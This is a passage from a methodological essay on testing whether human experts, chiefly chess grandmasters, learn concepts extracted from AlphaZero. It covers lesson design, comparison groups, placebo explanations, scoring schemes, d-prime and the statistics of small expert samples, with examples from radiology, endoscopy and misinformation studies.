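Experts can read a written rule in a minute, and it saves them from guessing what a set of examples has in common. But a concept vector is a list of numbers, so somebody has to write the rule. Usually the researchers look through the prototypes and describe their impression of them, and the experts learn that description. A rise in scores shows that the description is useful, but it may only express a familiar idea that happens to be common among the prototypes. If scores don't rise, a better description might still teach the concept.

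Schut and colleagues give more than one description of the concept that one grandmaster seemed to learn. One is a quiet move that prepares a sacrifice, and another is a plan that improves the player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster solved two test positions for this concept, finding 24.Bb3 in one and 22...Bc6 in the other. Bb3 drives a rook to a passive square and Bc6 discourages a pawn advance, so both fit the second description. Neither printed line contains a sacrifice, so a player who had learned to look for sacrifices might have missed both moves.

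A team can test its rule before using it in a lesson. It could give the rule to a few strong players who haven't seen the prototypes, show them 20 prototypes mixed with 20 similar positions, and ask which positions the rule covers. If the players do little better than chance, the rule doesn't describe the concept. Even a rule that passes may describe a different idea that applies to the same positions, so the team should include some foils among the 40.

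This problem is smaller for systems that learn explicit rules, because the researchers only have to translate an existing rule. With a concept vector, it is safer to teach from examples and treat a verbal rule as optional. A larger study could give the rule to half the participants and test whether it helps.

### Feedback on attempts

Learners can also choose a move in each lesson position before they see the answer, which then corrects any mistake they made. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) tested feedback that highlighted the parts of an image responsible for the correct label. Learners who received this feedback did better on average in later tests than learners taught by existing methods.

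The grandmasters received feedback only after they had finished the first phase. By then they may have forgotten why they had rejected AlphaZero's move. If the lesson uses different positions from the pre-test, participants can get feedback immediately without revealing the pre-test answers.

Any comparison group should get as much feedback as the group it is compared with. Otherwise the study will mix feedback with explanation, as the retinal study did.

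### Dialogue with the system

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious kind of lesson called "agentic interpretability", in which a large language model (LLM) teaches through conversation. The model tracks what the learner knows, offers help without waiting for a question, and adapts to the learner's answers, while the learner comes to understand better how the model works.

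Kim and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can manage alone. To test what someone has learned, they suggest using a function f that gives the machine's output for each case, such as whether a certain chess concept applies in a position. The person predicts the output for new cases, and the score is the proportion they get right. If researchers can't query f directly, they can measure a practical result instead, such as a rise in the player's rating.

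The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. In a dialogue, experts could ask about anything a printed line leaves unclear, but each expert would get a different lesson, which would make the study hard to repeat or control, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that models have little insight into why they perform well or badly. A model that describes a concept vector in conversation may therefore be making up a verbal rule, which would have all the problems described above.

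The interactive play that Schut and colleagues suggested is simpler and uses no words. Researchers can record every move the experts try, and give the comparison group equal time with the engine on unrelated positions.

### When explanations help and when they do harm

The experiments that grew out of Michie's criterion provide better evidence on explanations, since they compare people who receive a machine's explanation with people who study without one. Ai began with noughts and crosses, but explanations had no consistent effect on university students, school pupils or online workers. Many of the adults already played too well to improve. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the "Island Game", which is identical underlying play but which few people recognise. Players occupy territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

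Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose moves in 15 more. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct, and half the participants also saw words and pictures based on rules that a program had learned. The main analysis covered the 58 of 90 online workers whose pre-test scores were close to the average, 29 in each group.

The effect depended on how far ahead players had to look:

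- **Wins in one move.** Explanations made no clear difference. Looking for the winning move is as easy as applying a rule.
- **Wins in two moves.** The group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). The rule is short: make a move that leaves you with two threats to complete a line and your opponent with none.
- **Wins in three moves.** The scores of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005). This rule contains the two-move rule and adds conditions for the moves before it.

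The researchers conclude that a rule must be short enough to learn, and that applying it must be easier than solving the problem without it. People who remember only part of a long rule may do worse than if they had used their own judgement. A grandmaster could likewise do worse after remembering that AlphaZero gives up its queen but forgetting about the pawn on h6. The post-test positions were rotated and flipped copies of those in the pre-test, so some participants may have recognised them, but this applied equally to both groups.

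Participants were also bad at describing what they had learned. People who had seen explanations wrote 37 accounts of two-move wins, and the researchers rated two of them as high quality. An expert may still have learned to use a concept they can't state.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, studied the order of lessons. Online workers used a balance to arrange fruit by weight. Some first learned to merge two sorted rows into one, then practised sorting a jumbled row, while others practised sorting first. Those who learned merging first did better in the final sorting test (p = 0.001). Explanations of merging had no significant effect on scores in either task.

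People should probably learn the parts of a skill before the whole, but fresher practice may explain some of the difference between the groups. The people who practised sorting first then had the merging lesson before the final sorting test, whereas the others had only just practised sorting. A team could still try the idea with little extra work. In the 9.Bg5 example, it could first teach why a pawn on h6 weakens the king, then show the queen sacrifice, and finally show the bishop move that provokes the weakness.

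This study also used a test of abstract reasoning to check that the groups had similar ability. It replaced a sorting pre-test, which would have given everyone extra practice and interfered with the order of the lessons. Researchers who worry that a pre-test will teach participants something can use a similar substitute, but then they can't measure each person's improvement.

In the more recent fault-finding trial described earlier, Ai and colleagues compared self-study with two kinds of explanation, long ones written with language models and short ones written by experts. Among the 144 people analysed, neither kind had a significant effect overall. Among those who had started well, short explanations beat self-study on circuits by about one standard deviation, and long ones did not. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so the evidence is tentative, but it fits the Island Game results,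 and both are reasons to keep explanations short.

### What else could raise the scores

Participants may improve without learning the concept, and different comparisons expose different causes.

Experts may score higher on the post-test even without instruction, because they get used to the format and may need a few positions to warm up. A study can measure this effect with a group that takes both tests with an unrelated activity in place of instruction. This group's scores may also fall, because two hours of hard positions are tiring.

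A comparison group that gets no instruction doesn't reveal whether the lesson primed experts to look for odd moves, as described earlier, because its members never see the machine's answers. A better comparison group gets a lesson with equally surprising moves that are unrelated to the concept.

Schut and colleagues noticed that, in the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. They call this overthinking and suggest that players fell back on familiar strategies despite having learned the concept. It could equally mean that the lesson made players consider more unusual moves without teaching them when to trust those moves.

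AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A player who picks up these habits may improve on many concepts at once. Dharna and colleagues describe something similar in Go, where they say players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. To distinguish this general improvement from learning the concept, a team needs to compare the concept's examples with equally good positions solved by the same machine but selected without the concept vector. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for their AI student but not for the grandmasters.

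An expert who takes the tests at home and consults an engine only in the post-test will appear to have learned a great deal. Including positions that test an untaught concept helps detect this, because the engine will solve those too and scores on both concepts will rise. This comparison won't reveal whether someone used an engine to study the taught concept between the lesson and the post-test. Supervising the session, in person or by video, is simpler and more reliable.

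If the comparison group gets a placebo explanation, both groups see the same positions and moves but only one gets useful comments, so the difference between them shows only what the comments add. But experts may learn the concept from the positions alone. The placebo group will then learn it too, and the net gain will be close to zero even though the lesson worked. Testing the lesson as a whole requires giving the comparison group different positions.

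Testing players on an untaught concept as well can reveal all of these causes at once, if its positions are about as hard as those for the taught concept and their answers about as surprising. If the answers for the untaught concept are all natural moves, a player who has started looking for odd moves will do worse on it, and the lesson will seem more effective than it was.

### A placebo in a chess lesson

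Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested placebo explanations in chess. They taught online workers about forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Workers solved up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles without help. When they made a mistake in practice, the program recommended the best move. One group got only this recommendation. A second group also got a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

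The score for each puzzle combined accuracy with speed:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Each puzzle needed two correct moves, so a player who made no mistakes and took 30 seconds would score 1/√60, or 0.129.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

For a player who makes no mistakes, the three test scores correspond to about 41, 48 and 30 seconds. The only significant difference in the test was between useful explanations and placebos (p = 0.024), so useful explanations did not do significantly better than none. During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group with no explanations (p = 0.024), although the placebo comments contained no information about chess. If the researchers had measured people only while the program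 was helping them, the placebo group would have scored highest.

The three groups were about equally satisfied, with no significant differences in how they rated the practice session or the program. They also gave similar ratings for how much the program explained. This supports the researchers' argument that satisfaction is a bad measure of teaching. But people who received no explanations were about as satisfied as the others, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality.

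A more serious problem with the test scores is that Shymanski and colleagues analysed only 208 of the workers' 371 attempts at test puzzles. They excluded attempts that workers didn't complete, that took more than five minutes or that included more than ten mistakes. Each group lost a similar share, 43% to 44%, which is somewhat reassuring. But whether someone finishes a puzzle depends partly on what they have learned, so the exclusions remove some of the failures the test was meant to detect. The exclusions could even hide a benefit, because if useful explanations helped weak players finish slowly instead of giving up, those slow attempts would lower the group's average. Scoring unfinished puzzles as zero would have kept everyone in the comparison.

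The exclusions in the Island Game study are less worrying, because they depended on pre-test scores, which the lesson could not have affected.

The 208 attempts also came from only 70 people. Repeated attempts by one person provide less information than attempts by different people, so an analysis that treats them as independent will make the evidence look stronger than it is. Every group read a page about forks and pins before starting, which left less for the useful explanations to add.

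I think the study makes a reasonable case for including a placebo, but not for using it as the only comparison. The placebo group had the lowest average test score in this study, as it did in the warbler experiment, so a lesson may look more effective when compared with a placebo than with no explanation.

### Four designs

The simplest design tests one group before and after the lesson, as in the AlphaZero study. The researchers teach everyone the concept and use all of the experts' time on it. But they can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effects of the other causes above.

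Random assignment solves this if the comparison group gets a suitable alternative. It works well with dozens of people, but with eight grandmasters each group would have only four, and one player's bad day could change the result. Some experts may also refuse to spend five hours on a study if they might learn nothing, though the researchers can offer them the lesson afterwards.

In a two-concept design, every expert takes tests on concepts A and B but learns only one of them, chosen at random. The untaught concept serves as the comparison. Being tired or unusually good at puzzles affects an expert's scores on both concepts, so these differences between experts largely cancel. The drawback is that half of each test covers a concept the expert doesn't learn.

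With staggered starts, everyone learns the same concept, but at different, randomly chosen times, and takes several tests along the way. If each person's score rises just after their own lesson, practice is an unlikely explanation, because those still waiting have practiced as much without the same rise. This design is useful when there is only one concept and every expert wants to learn it. But the lesson also introduces odd moves and general ideas along with the concept, so the design can't separate their effects. It also requires a new matched form of the test each time.

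| Design | What it rules out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One group before and after | Almost nothing | None beyond the tests and lesson |
| Random assignment to groups | Whatever the comparison group shares with the taught group | Many experts |
| One of two concepts | Practice, odd moves and general lessons, if the concepts are well matched | Twice as many test positions |
| Staggered starts | Practice and outside events | Several tests per expert |

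For a small group of experts, the two-concept design is usually the best choice.

### An example with eight experts

Suppose a team has extracted two chess concepts, A and B, and recruited eight grandmasters. It randomly chooses four to learn A, and the other four learn B. Each test has six positions for each concept, of which four are prototypes and two are foils. The session takes about five hours:

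1. **Pre-test, two hours.** The player solves 12 positions, with about ten minutes for each. The positions for A and B are mixed together without labels, and the player gets no feedback.
2. **Lesson, one hour.** The player studies eight new positions for one concept, arranged in four contrasting pairs. They attempt each position, then see the machine's move and lines.
3. **Post-test, two hours.** The player solves 12 new positions, again mixed and without feedback.

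Each player gives 24 scored answers and sees 32 positions in total, about as many as the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study. Within each group of four, two players take form X first and two take form Y first. A supervisor watches by video to prevent engine use. The lessons on A and B have the same length and format, and the team doesn't add a verbal rule to either.

To see how the comparison works, let t be the number of extra positions a player solves because of the lesson on the taught concept. Let g be the rise on both concepts from practice, odd moves and general lessons. Scores on one concept may also rise for reasons of its own, perhaps because practice helps more with that type of position, so let a and b be these extra rises for A and B. The expected net gains are:

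- For players who learn A: (t + g + a) − (g + b) = t + a − b
- For players who learn B: (t + g + b) − (g + a) = t + b − a

Comparing the taught and untaught concepts within each player removes the general rise in scores. Averaging the two groups' results then removes the differences between the concepts and leaves t, the effect of teaching. If one lesson works better than the other, the result is the average of their effects. Teaching A to everyone and using B only for comparison would leave a − b in the result.

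This calculation assumes that learning one concept doesn't help with the other. If the lesson on A also raises scores on B by s positions because the concepts share an idea, and the lesson on B does the same for A, the average net gain will be t − s. The team should therefore choose concepts that involve different plans, and check that the prototypes for one don't score highly on the other's vector. If scores still rise equally on both, the team can't tell whether the experts learned something general about the machine's play or the concepts overlap.

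## Scoring answers and measuring improvement

The eight grandmasters in the example give 192 answers in total, half before the lesson and half after. To calculate a net gain from these, researchers have to decide what counts as a good answer, who judges it and how to compare players who start at different levels. They should make these choices before seeing any answers, because each one can change the result.

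### Four scores for one answer

In one AlphaZero puzzle from Schut and colleagues, a grandmaster playing White attacked with 18.Bxh7, which leads only to a draw. AlphaZero plays 18.f3, a quiet pawn move that keeps White's advantage. The grandmaster also considered Re3, Be4 and Be1, and wrote that White would be clearly better after protecting a pawn, because Black's pawn structure is weak. Researchers could score this answer in four ways.

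| Score | How it works | Result for 18.Bxh7 |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 for the move in the answer key, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Loss | Winning chances given up compared with the best move | 0.18 lost |
| Rank | 1 if the right move is the player's first choice, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Reason | 1 point for the aim of the right move and 1 for how the move achieves it | 1 of 2 |

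The marking scheme for reasons is invented, and the loss assumes that an engine rates White one pawn ahead after 18.f3. On these assumptions, the grandmaster understood what White should aim for but never found the move.

The match score is the simplest measure and leaves the least to a grader's judgement, but it gives a blunder and a near miss the same score. In another puzzle, AlphaZero plays 5...Bf5 and the grandmaster chose 5...Bh5, the main alternative in AlphaZero's printed lines. The grandmaster gets zero, although the move may be almost as good.

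The loss score corrects this. Engines give evaluations in pawns, but the same number of pawns matters much less when one side is already winning. Lichess therefore converts an evaluation of c hundredths of a pawn into winning chances:

winning chances = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1

A player who falls from two pawns ahead to level loses 0.35 on this scale, while one who falls from nine pawns ahead to seven loses only 0.07. Researchers should also cap the loss for any one position. Otherwise one blunder that loses 0.8 will count as much as eight missed positional moves that lose 0.1 each, and the average will mostly measure blunders.

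Ai and colleagues used a graded score of this kind in their fault-finding trial. They scored each answer by how much uncertainty about the fault the chosen test would remove. For example, if eight faults are equally likely, a test that splits them four and four removes one bit of uncertainty, and a test that separates one fault from the other seven removes about 0.54 bits. This is a good score because it follows from the logic of the task and doesn't rely on a machine's evaluation.

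In chess, a small loss shows that a player chose a good move, but the player may not have used the concept. In the 58...g4 puzzle, for example, any drawing move would get full marks on this measure. For most studies, the best main score is probably whether the player's move is on a short list of acceptable moves, checked by a second engine, with the loss as a supporting measure.

### Moves that players considered and rejected

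The rank score gives some credit to a player who considers the right move but prefers another. Schut and colleagues often saw this in the last phase and counted those answers as wrong. In their failed example, the grandmaster considered 18.a4 but rejected it because Black can reply 18...Rc5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed on c5 and keeps advancing the pawn.

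Marking an answer wrong when the player considered the right move but rejected it is reasonable for the main score, since a rejected move can't help the player win. But the reason the player missed the move matters for the lesson. A player who never thinks of a4 may need more examples, while one who rejects it because of 18...Rc5 needs to see what happens after that reply.

Foils can show whether considering the concept's move is a sign of learning. If players start to list the move in prototypes but not in foils, they are beginning to recognise where it belongs. If they list it equally often in both, the lesson has only led them to consider more moves.

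Schut and colleagues asked for either one move or a ranked list of candidates. To use the rank score, researchers should ask everyone for exactly three moves in both tests, because a player who lists six has more chances to include the right one.

### Right moves for the wrong reasons

Schut and colleagues count a right move with incorrect reasoning as wrong. This protects against lucky guesses, but graders still have to decide how much of the reasoning must be right. Before the lesson, one grandmaster found 33.g4 and understood the general plan, but missed a later queen move to g2. After a lesson on a different concept, a grandmaster found 10.Ndf4 but missed the knight retreat to g1 that follows. The researchers describe both players as having found the right move. A stricter grader might have failed both answers, while one who wanted the lesson to work might have failed only the answer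 given before it.

Graders should not know whether an answer came from the pre-test or the post-test, or whether the player had learned the concept. The rule can only lower scores, so applying it more strictly to the pre-test would show a gain even if players hadn't improved. Marking down three more answers out of 48 lowers the score by about 6 percentage points. Schut and colleagues' account of their scoring doesn't mention blinding, and a grader who knew which puzzles each player received in each phase could have identified which answers came from the pre-test.

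Counterbalanced forms help hide whether an answer came from the pre-test or the post-test. Each position appears in the pre-test for some participants and the post-test for others, so graders can't tell from the position alone. Someone outside the grading team should also remove dates and phrases such as "as in the lesson", then shuffle the answers. Two graders should mark the answers separately, then settle their differences and report how often their original marks agreed.

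Explanations also need a written marking scheme. *Improvement of radiographer commenting accuracy of the appendicular skeleton* (Williams, Baird and colleagues, 2018) provides a useful model. Eight Australian radiographers were taught to write comments on X-rays of limbs. A comment had to answer the clinical question, as judged against a radiologist's report. It could earn part marks if the X-ray showed several abnormalities, and the scheme ignored incidental findings that would not affect treatment. A scheme for 9.Bg5 might similarly require the player to mention provoking the pawn to h6 and one benefit of doing so, without requiring any mention of the queen sacrifice four moves later.

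Even a fair grader can miss real learning by requiring reasons for answers. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* notes that people easily tell male faces from female ones but struggle to explain how. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe an experiment in which people told true headlines from false ones better than chance, although they said they were guessing or using intuition for most of them. A grandmaster may similarly find the right move but give only "feels right" as the reason. It is safer to mark a correct move wrong only when the stated reason is clearly mistaken, and to publish the scores with and without this rule.

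### Three measures of gain

The raw gain is the post-test score minus the pre-test score. The second measure, gain as a share of the room left, divides the raw gain by the most the player could have gained:

share of room left = (post-test − pre-test) / (maximum − pre-test)

The four AlphaZero grandmasters look different on the two measures.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Raw gain | Share of room left |
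|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 points | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 points | 38% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 points | 22% |
| 4 | 38% | 47% | 9 points | 15% |

The first player learned far more than the second by raw gain, but the two are almost level by the share of room left. Raw gain is the better measure if a lesson adds the same number of correct answers wherever a player starts, and the share of room left is better if a lesson corrects the same proportion of the answers a player would have missed. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for chess concepts.

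A high starting score distorts both the raw gain and the gain as a share of the possible improvement. A player who goes from 11 out of 12 to 12 gains only 8 percentage points but achieves 100% of the possible improvement. If the same player drops to 10 instead, the second measure is −100%. One or two answers can change it that much, so averaging it over a few experts is a bad idea.

When the starting score is low, neither measure corrects for bad luck in the pre-test or for a floor effect that hides real progress.

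The zero point of the scale also has to mean no knowledge, which in the retinal study by Delavari and colleagues is the 50% that people would score by guessing. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9%, which is 30% of the possible improvement if the maximum is 100%. Ipek Oruç, who led the study, takes the remaining gap as a sign that more differences remain to be found, according to a Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute news item, *novel ai model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). She may be right, but if the realistic maximum is 73%, the network's better result, the ophthalmologists achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement.

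Delavari and colleagues also report the improvement as a Cohen's d of 2.63. Cohen's d divides the gain by the spread in people's scores, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The value is so high mainly because the ophthalmologists' scores were very similar. The same 14-point gain would give a much smaller d among chess players whose scores differed widely.

Net gain, the third measure, is the improvement on the taught concept minus the improvement on the untaught one. It only works well if both concepts start at similar scores. Suppose a lesson is useless, but practice alone raises scores by up to 20 points. If the taught concept starts at 25% and the untaught one at 90%, the taught concept rises to 45%, while the untaught one can rise only to 100%. The useless lesson then has a net gain of 10 points.

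### The eight grandmasters' results

In the example, each grandmaster answers six positions per concept in each test, for a total of 48 answers per concept. Suppose they score as follows.

| Concept | Before | After | Raw gain | Share of room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 12 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 25 points | 33% |
| Untaught | 12 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 10 points | 14% |

The net gain is about 15 points, or seven answers out of 48, which is slightly less than one extra correct answer per player. Without the untaught concept for comparison, the reported gain would have been the full 25 points, although about two fifths of that improvement also happened without teaching.

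The result is promising, but with eight players it needs a confidence interval before anyone relies on it. The totals also combine two kinds of position, so they don't show how players did on each.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Each test yields 48 answers on the taught concept, 32 to prototypes and 16 to foils. Playing the concept's move counts as a hit in a prototype and as a false alarm in a foil. Any other wrong move in a foil is a mistake but not a false alarm.

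A measure called d-prime, written d′, compares the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.125) is −1.15. A d′ of zero means that players use the concept equally often where it works and where it doesn't. d′ is a different measure from Cohen's d.

Two very different outcomes could produce the eight grandmasters' total of 24.

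| | Pre-test | Post-test, selective use | Post-test, use everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes solved (hits) | 4 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Foils solved | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| False alarms | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Total solved | 12 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| d′ | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |

Players who use the concept selectively find its move four times as often in prototypes and are no more likely to play it mistakenly in foils, so they have learned something about when it applies. Players who use it everywhere play the move in 69% of both prototypes and foils. They have learned what the move looks like but not when to play it, which could lose them points in a real game.

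The net gain is 15 points whether players use the taught idea selectively or everywhere. Comparing with the untaught concept removes the effect of a general taste for odd moves, but it doesn't detect overuse of the taught idea. The test also rewards overuse, because it contains twice as many prototypes as foils. If the two kinds of position counted equally, the raw gain would be 19 points with selective use and 9 with use everywhere.

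A related measure describes how readily players use the concept, regardless of whether they are right:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

High values mean reluctance. In the example, c starts at 1.15 and falls to 0.58 with selective use, but to −0.49 with use everywhere.

With two foils per test, a single player's false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so researchers have to pool answers or include many more foils. They also need to correct rates of 0% or 100%, because the z-score of either is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the rate's numerator and 1 to its denominator.

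Psychologists designed d′ for yes-or-no questions, whereas a chess player chooses among dozens of moves. Researchers could add a short yes-or-no test at the end, in which players see a move and judge whether it is best. Judging a move is easier than finding it, so this test can't replace the main one, but it would leave room for many more foils in the same time.

### When people learn to say yes or no more often

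*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) shows why researchers should report false alarms. In the study, 25 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 mammograms chosen to teach them to spot spiky masses that they often missed. They got feedback when they finished, then read another 60. The proportion of cancer cases they detected rose by 11.4%, but specificity, the proportion of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell by 18.5%.

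The area under the curve, which combines both kinds of error, fell by 5.4%. A version that also requires readers to mark the right place rose by 11%. The radiologists may therefore have become better at locating tumours but too ready to see them. However, the second set was harder, with 75% of its cancers in dense breasts compared with 36% in the first, and everyone read the sets in the same order. The study can't separate these effects from the lesson's. Trieu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the normal cases to reduce false alarms, so the lesson had no real foils.

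An apparent improvement can also come from a general shift in how people answer. Bad News is an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation by having them spread it in the game. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, found that players rated fake headlines as much less reliable afterwards (d = 0.60). But a later analysis of the same data, summarised by Seabrooke and colleagues, found that players had become more sceptical of headlines in general (d = 0.47) and hardly any better at telling true from false (d = 0.09, not significant).

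Seabrooke and colleagues then tested the game on 150 Indian participants. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had found a clear improvement in telling true headlines from false ones, but it had not counterbalanced the headlines. With counterbalancing, the area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. But headline order may not explain the earlier result, because the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either.

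The choice of test items also matters. Graham, Skov and colleagues note in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that general scepticism can look like a benefit if people initially believe the false items and doubt the true ones. In chess, foils that would tempt nobody could make overuse of the concept look like understanding. Researchers should check in a pilot that the concept's move tempts at least some players in these foils.

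Learning the exceptions to a rule may make people less accurate on the rule itself. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people and networks learned a rule that had exceptions. Both recovered their accuracy on the exceptions but lost some accuracy on the rule. A chess lesson with many contrasting pairs might similarly make players a little less willing to use the concept where it works. The lesson would still help overall if false alarms fell by more than correct uses did.

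Group averages can also hide differences between people. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* followed 15 people through nine phases of training. Their d′ tended to rise for nine of them and fall for six. Random variation could easily produce that split, so the split alone is little reason to call the nine "learners". The nine also improved between separate tests before and after training, which is stronger evidence that they learned. In a study with eight expert players, researchers should publish each player's scores if the players agree.

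### Does the learning last?

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study took their last test soon after the lesson, so their scores don't measure what they remembered a month later. Researchers can test this by adding a delayed post-test with a third matched form. They should include the untaught concept again, give no feedback on the first post-test, and ask what the players have studied in the meantime.

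Williams and colleagues tested their eight radiographers before the first of two 16-week courses, after the second, and again six months later. The average score rose from 77.5% to 83.6%, then fell to 80.0%, so about 40% of the gain remained. The drop was not statistically significant, but with eight people this is weak evidence that they forgot nothing. Their hospital had not yet started asking radiographers for comments, so they had little chance to practise.

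Even the original gain is uncertain. The first test covered shoulders and arms, and the test after the second course covered hips and legs. Neither course produced a significant gain between its own pre-test and post-test, and there was no comparison group.

The false alarms are even harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues report that specificity fell from 84.7% after training to 68.3% six months later, which would mean that participants described many more healthy limbs as abnormal. But the eight individual figures they list for the test after training average 67.5%, and if those are right, specificity did not fall. Each person's figure also seems to be based on only five normal images, so a single mistake changes it by 20 percentage points.

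Better evidence comes from bowel cancer screening. Serrated polyps are flat, pale growths that doctors easily miss and that can turn into cancer. In *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection*, Bleijenberg, van Leerdam and colleagues (2020) gave Dutch endoscopists two 45-minute talks on these polyps, about three years apart. The researchers then used national screening records to measure how often the doctors found them in the upper part of the colon.

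| Year | 17 trained endoscopists | 100 untrained endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, before training | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 2015 | 12.5% | About 10% |
| 2016 | 13.0% | About 10% |
| 2017 | 15.1% | About 10% |
| 2018 | 15.6% | About 10% |

These figures come from more than 55,000 examinations done in ordinary practice after the first talk, with a comparison group. The doctors' detection rate kept rising while the radiographers' scores slipped, perhaps because doctors who perform hundreds of examinations a year get plenty of practice.

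However, Bleijenberg and colleagues did not assign doctors to the talks at random. They also left 11 doctors out of the main analysis because they missed a session. Those doctors improved only from 10.6% to 12.8%, which was not significantly better than the untrained group. People who attend every session may be more conscientious to begin with.

The study also tested something close to an untaught concept, because the talks focused on serrated polyps but the researchers also measured how often doctors found adenomas, the more familiar kind. The trained doctors became better than the others at finding both. Before training, both groups found adenomas in 66% of patients. Afterwards, the trained group found them in 68.5% and the other group in 64%. The trained group's odds of finding a polyp were 1.49 times the other group's for serrated polyps and 1.20 times for adenomas. Some of the improvement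 therefore probably came from more careful examination in general, and some from knowing what serrated polyps look like.

### Does it carry over to new situations?

A post-test with new positions already measures some transfer, but the positions may closely resemble those in the lesson. Scores on studied and new items can differ widely. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, people started with a d′ close to zero and then practised on X-rays. Twelve people on a 30-image training schedule scored much higher on the images they had studied than another twelve on a 60-image schedule (a d′ of 1.58 compared with 0.88), but slightly lower on new images (0.88 compared with 1.01).

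A chess study can test wider transfer by leaving one opening or one phase of the game out of the lesson, then including it in the post-test. It can also teach a concept from White's side and test it from Black's. The AlphaZero study gives a small hint of this kind of transfer. Schut and colleagues print two lesson puzzles for their successful concept, both with White to move, but one of the two test puzzles the grandmaster solved had a Black move, 22...Bc6, as its answer.

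If players do well on familiar openings and badly on others, they may have learned a useful opening idea instead of a general principle. Their success on the familiar openings still counts, but researchers should describe the concept in those narrower terms.

Performance in real games matters most but is the hardest to measure, and a player's rating is almost useless for testing a single concept. Suppose a concept comes up in one game out of ten, and using it turns a draw into a win 10% of the time. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so the concept is worth 0.05 points in those games, or 0.005 points per game overall. Results have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points per game, so it would take 6,400 games just to make the standard error as small as the effect.

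It is more practical to search the players' games from before and after the study for positions that match the prototypes, and count how often the players choose the concept's move. The same count for the untaught concept would show whether their style had changed overall. Researchers would also need to count false alarms, as in the laboratory test. Opponents may avoid positions where a player has become dangerous, but this is unlikely to matter much for a concept nobody has named.

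### What experts' comments can support

People can admire an idea without being able to use it. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever", "very interesting" and "something new". This is encouraging, since they have seen a great deal of chess and didn't have to praise the ideas, but they commented after seeing the solutions and knew the moves came from a very strong program. In the placebo study, people were about equally satisfied whatever explanation they received.

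Confidence is also a poor measure of improvement. Williams and colleagues mention informal feedback that their course made radiographers more confident, but the scores suggest that much of the benefit was gone six months later.

Comments are better evidence than match scores of how a player thinks, especially if the player writes them before seeing the answer. They can show that a player considered the right move and which reply put them off, or that a player chose the right move by mistake. They can also reveal faults in the test that the scores would not, as the grandmaster's objection to 58...g4 did.

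Comments about novelty are useful as leads, but an idea that is new to one grandmaster may be known to other specialists. Researchers should take it seriously when a grandmaster calls an idea familiar, because this counts against the claim they hope to make. For example, after seeing 18.f3, the player who had chosen 18.Bxh7 called that choice "too emotional" and described the position, apparently including AlphaZero's plan, as "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

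Researchers can make such remarks easier to check by asking every player whether they have seen the idea in each solution before and, if so, where. If a player names a game or a book, the researchers can look it up.

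## Drawing statistical conclusions from a few experts

The eight grandmasters in the example had a net gain of 15 percentage points, but that figure describes only their performance on certain positions in one session. Researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that grandmasters in general can learn the concept. To do so, they have to estimate how much the result might have changed with other people, concepts or positions.

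### Three samples in one study

A teaching study draws three samples. In the AlphaZero study, the four grandmasters stand for other players of their strength, the 13 concepts stand for the others that passed the filters, and the puzzles stand for all the positions that exemplify those concepts. Each sample adds uncertainty to the average gain. As a rough guide, the standard error, which measures how far the average would typically stray from the truth, is

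√(P²/4 + C²/13 + E²)

P is how much the true gain varies between players, C is how much it varies between concepts, and E is the uncertainty from individual answers, including luck in which positions came up. E was about 9.5 percentage points. If P and C were both 15 points, the standard error would be about 13 points.

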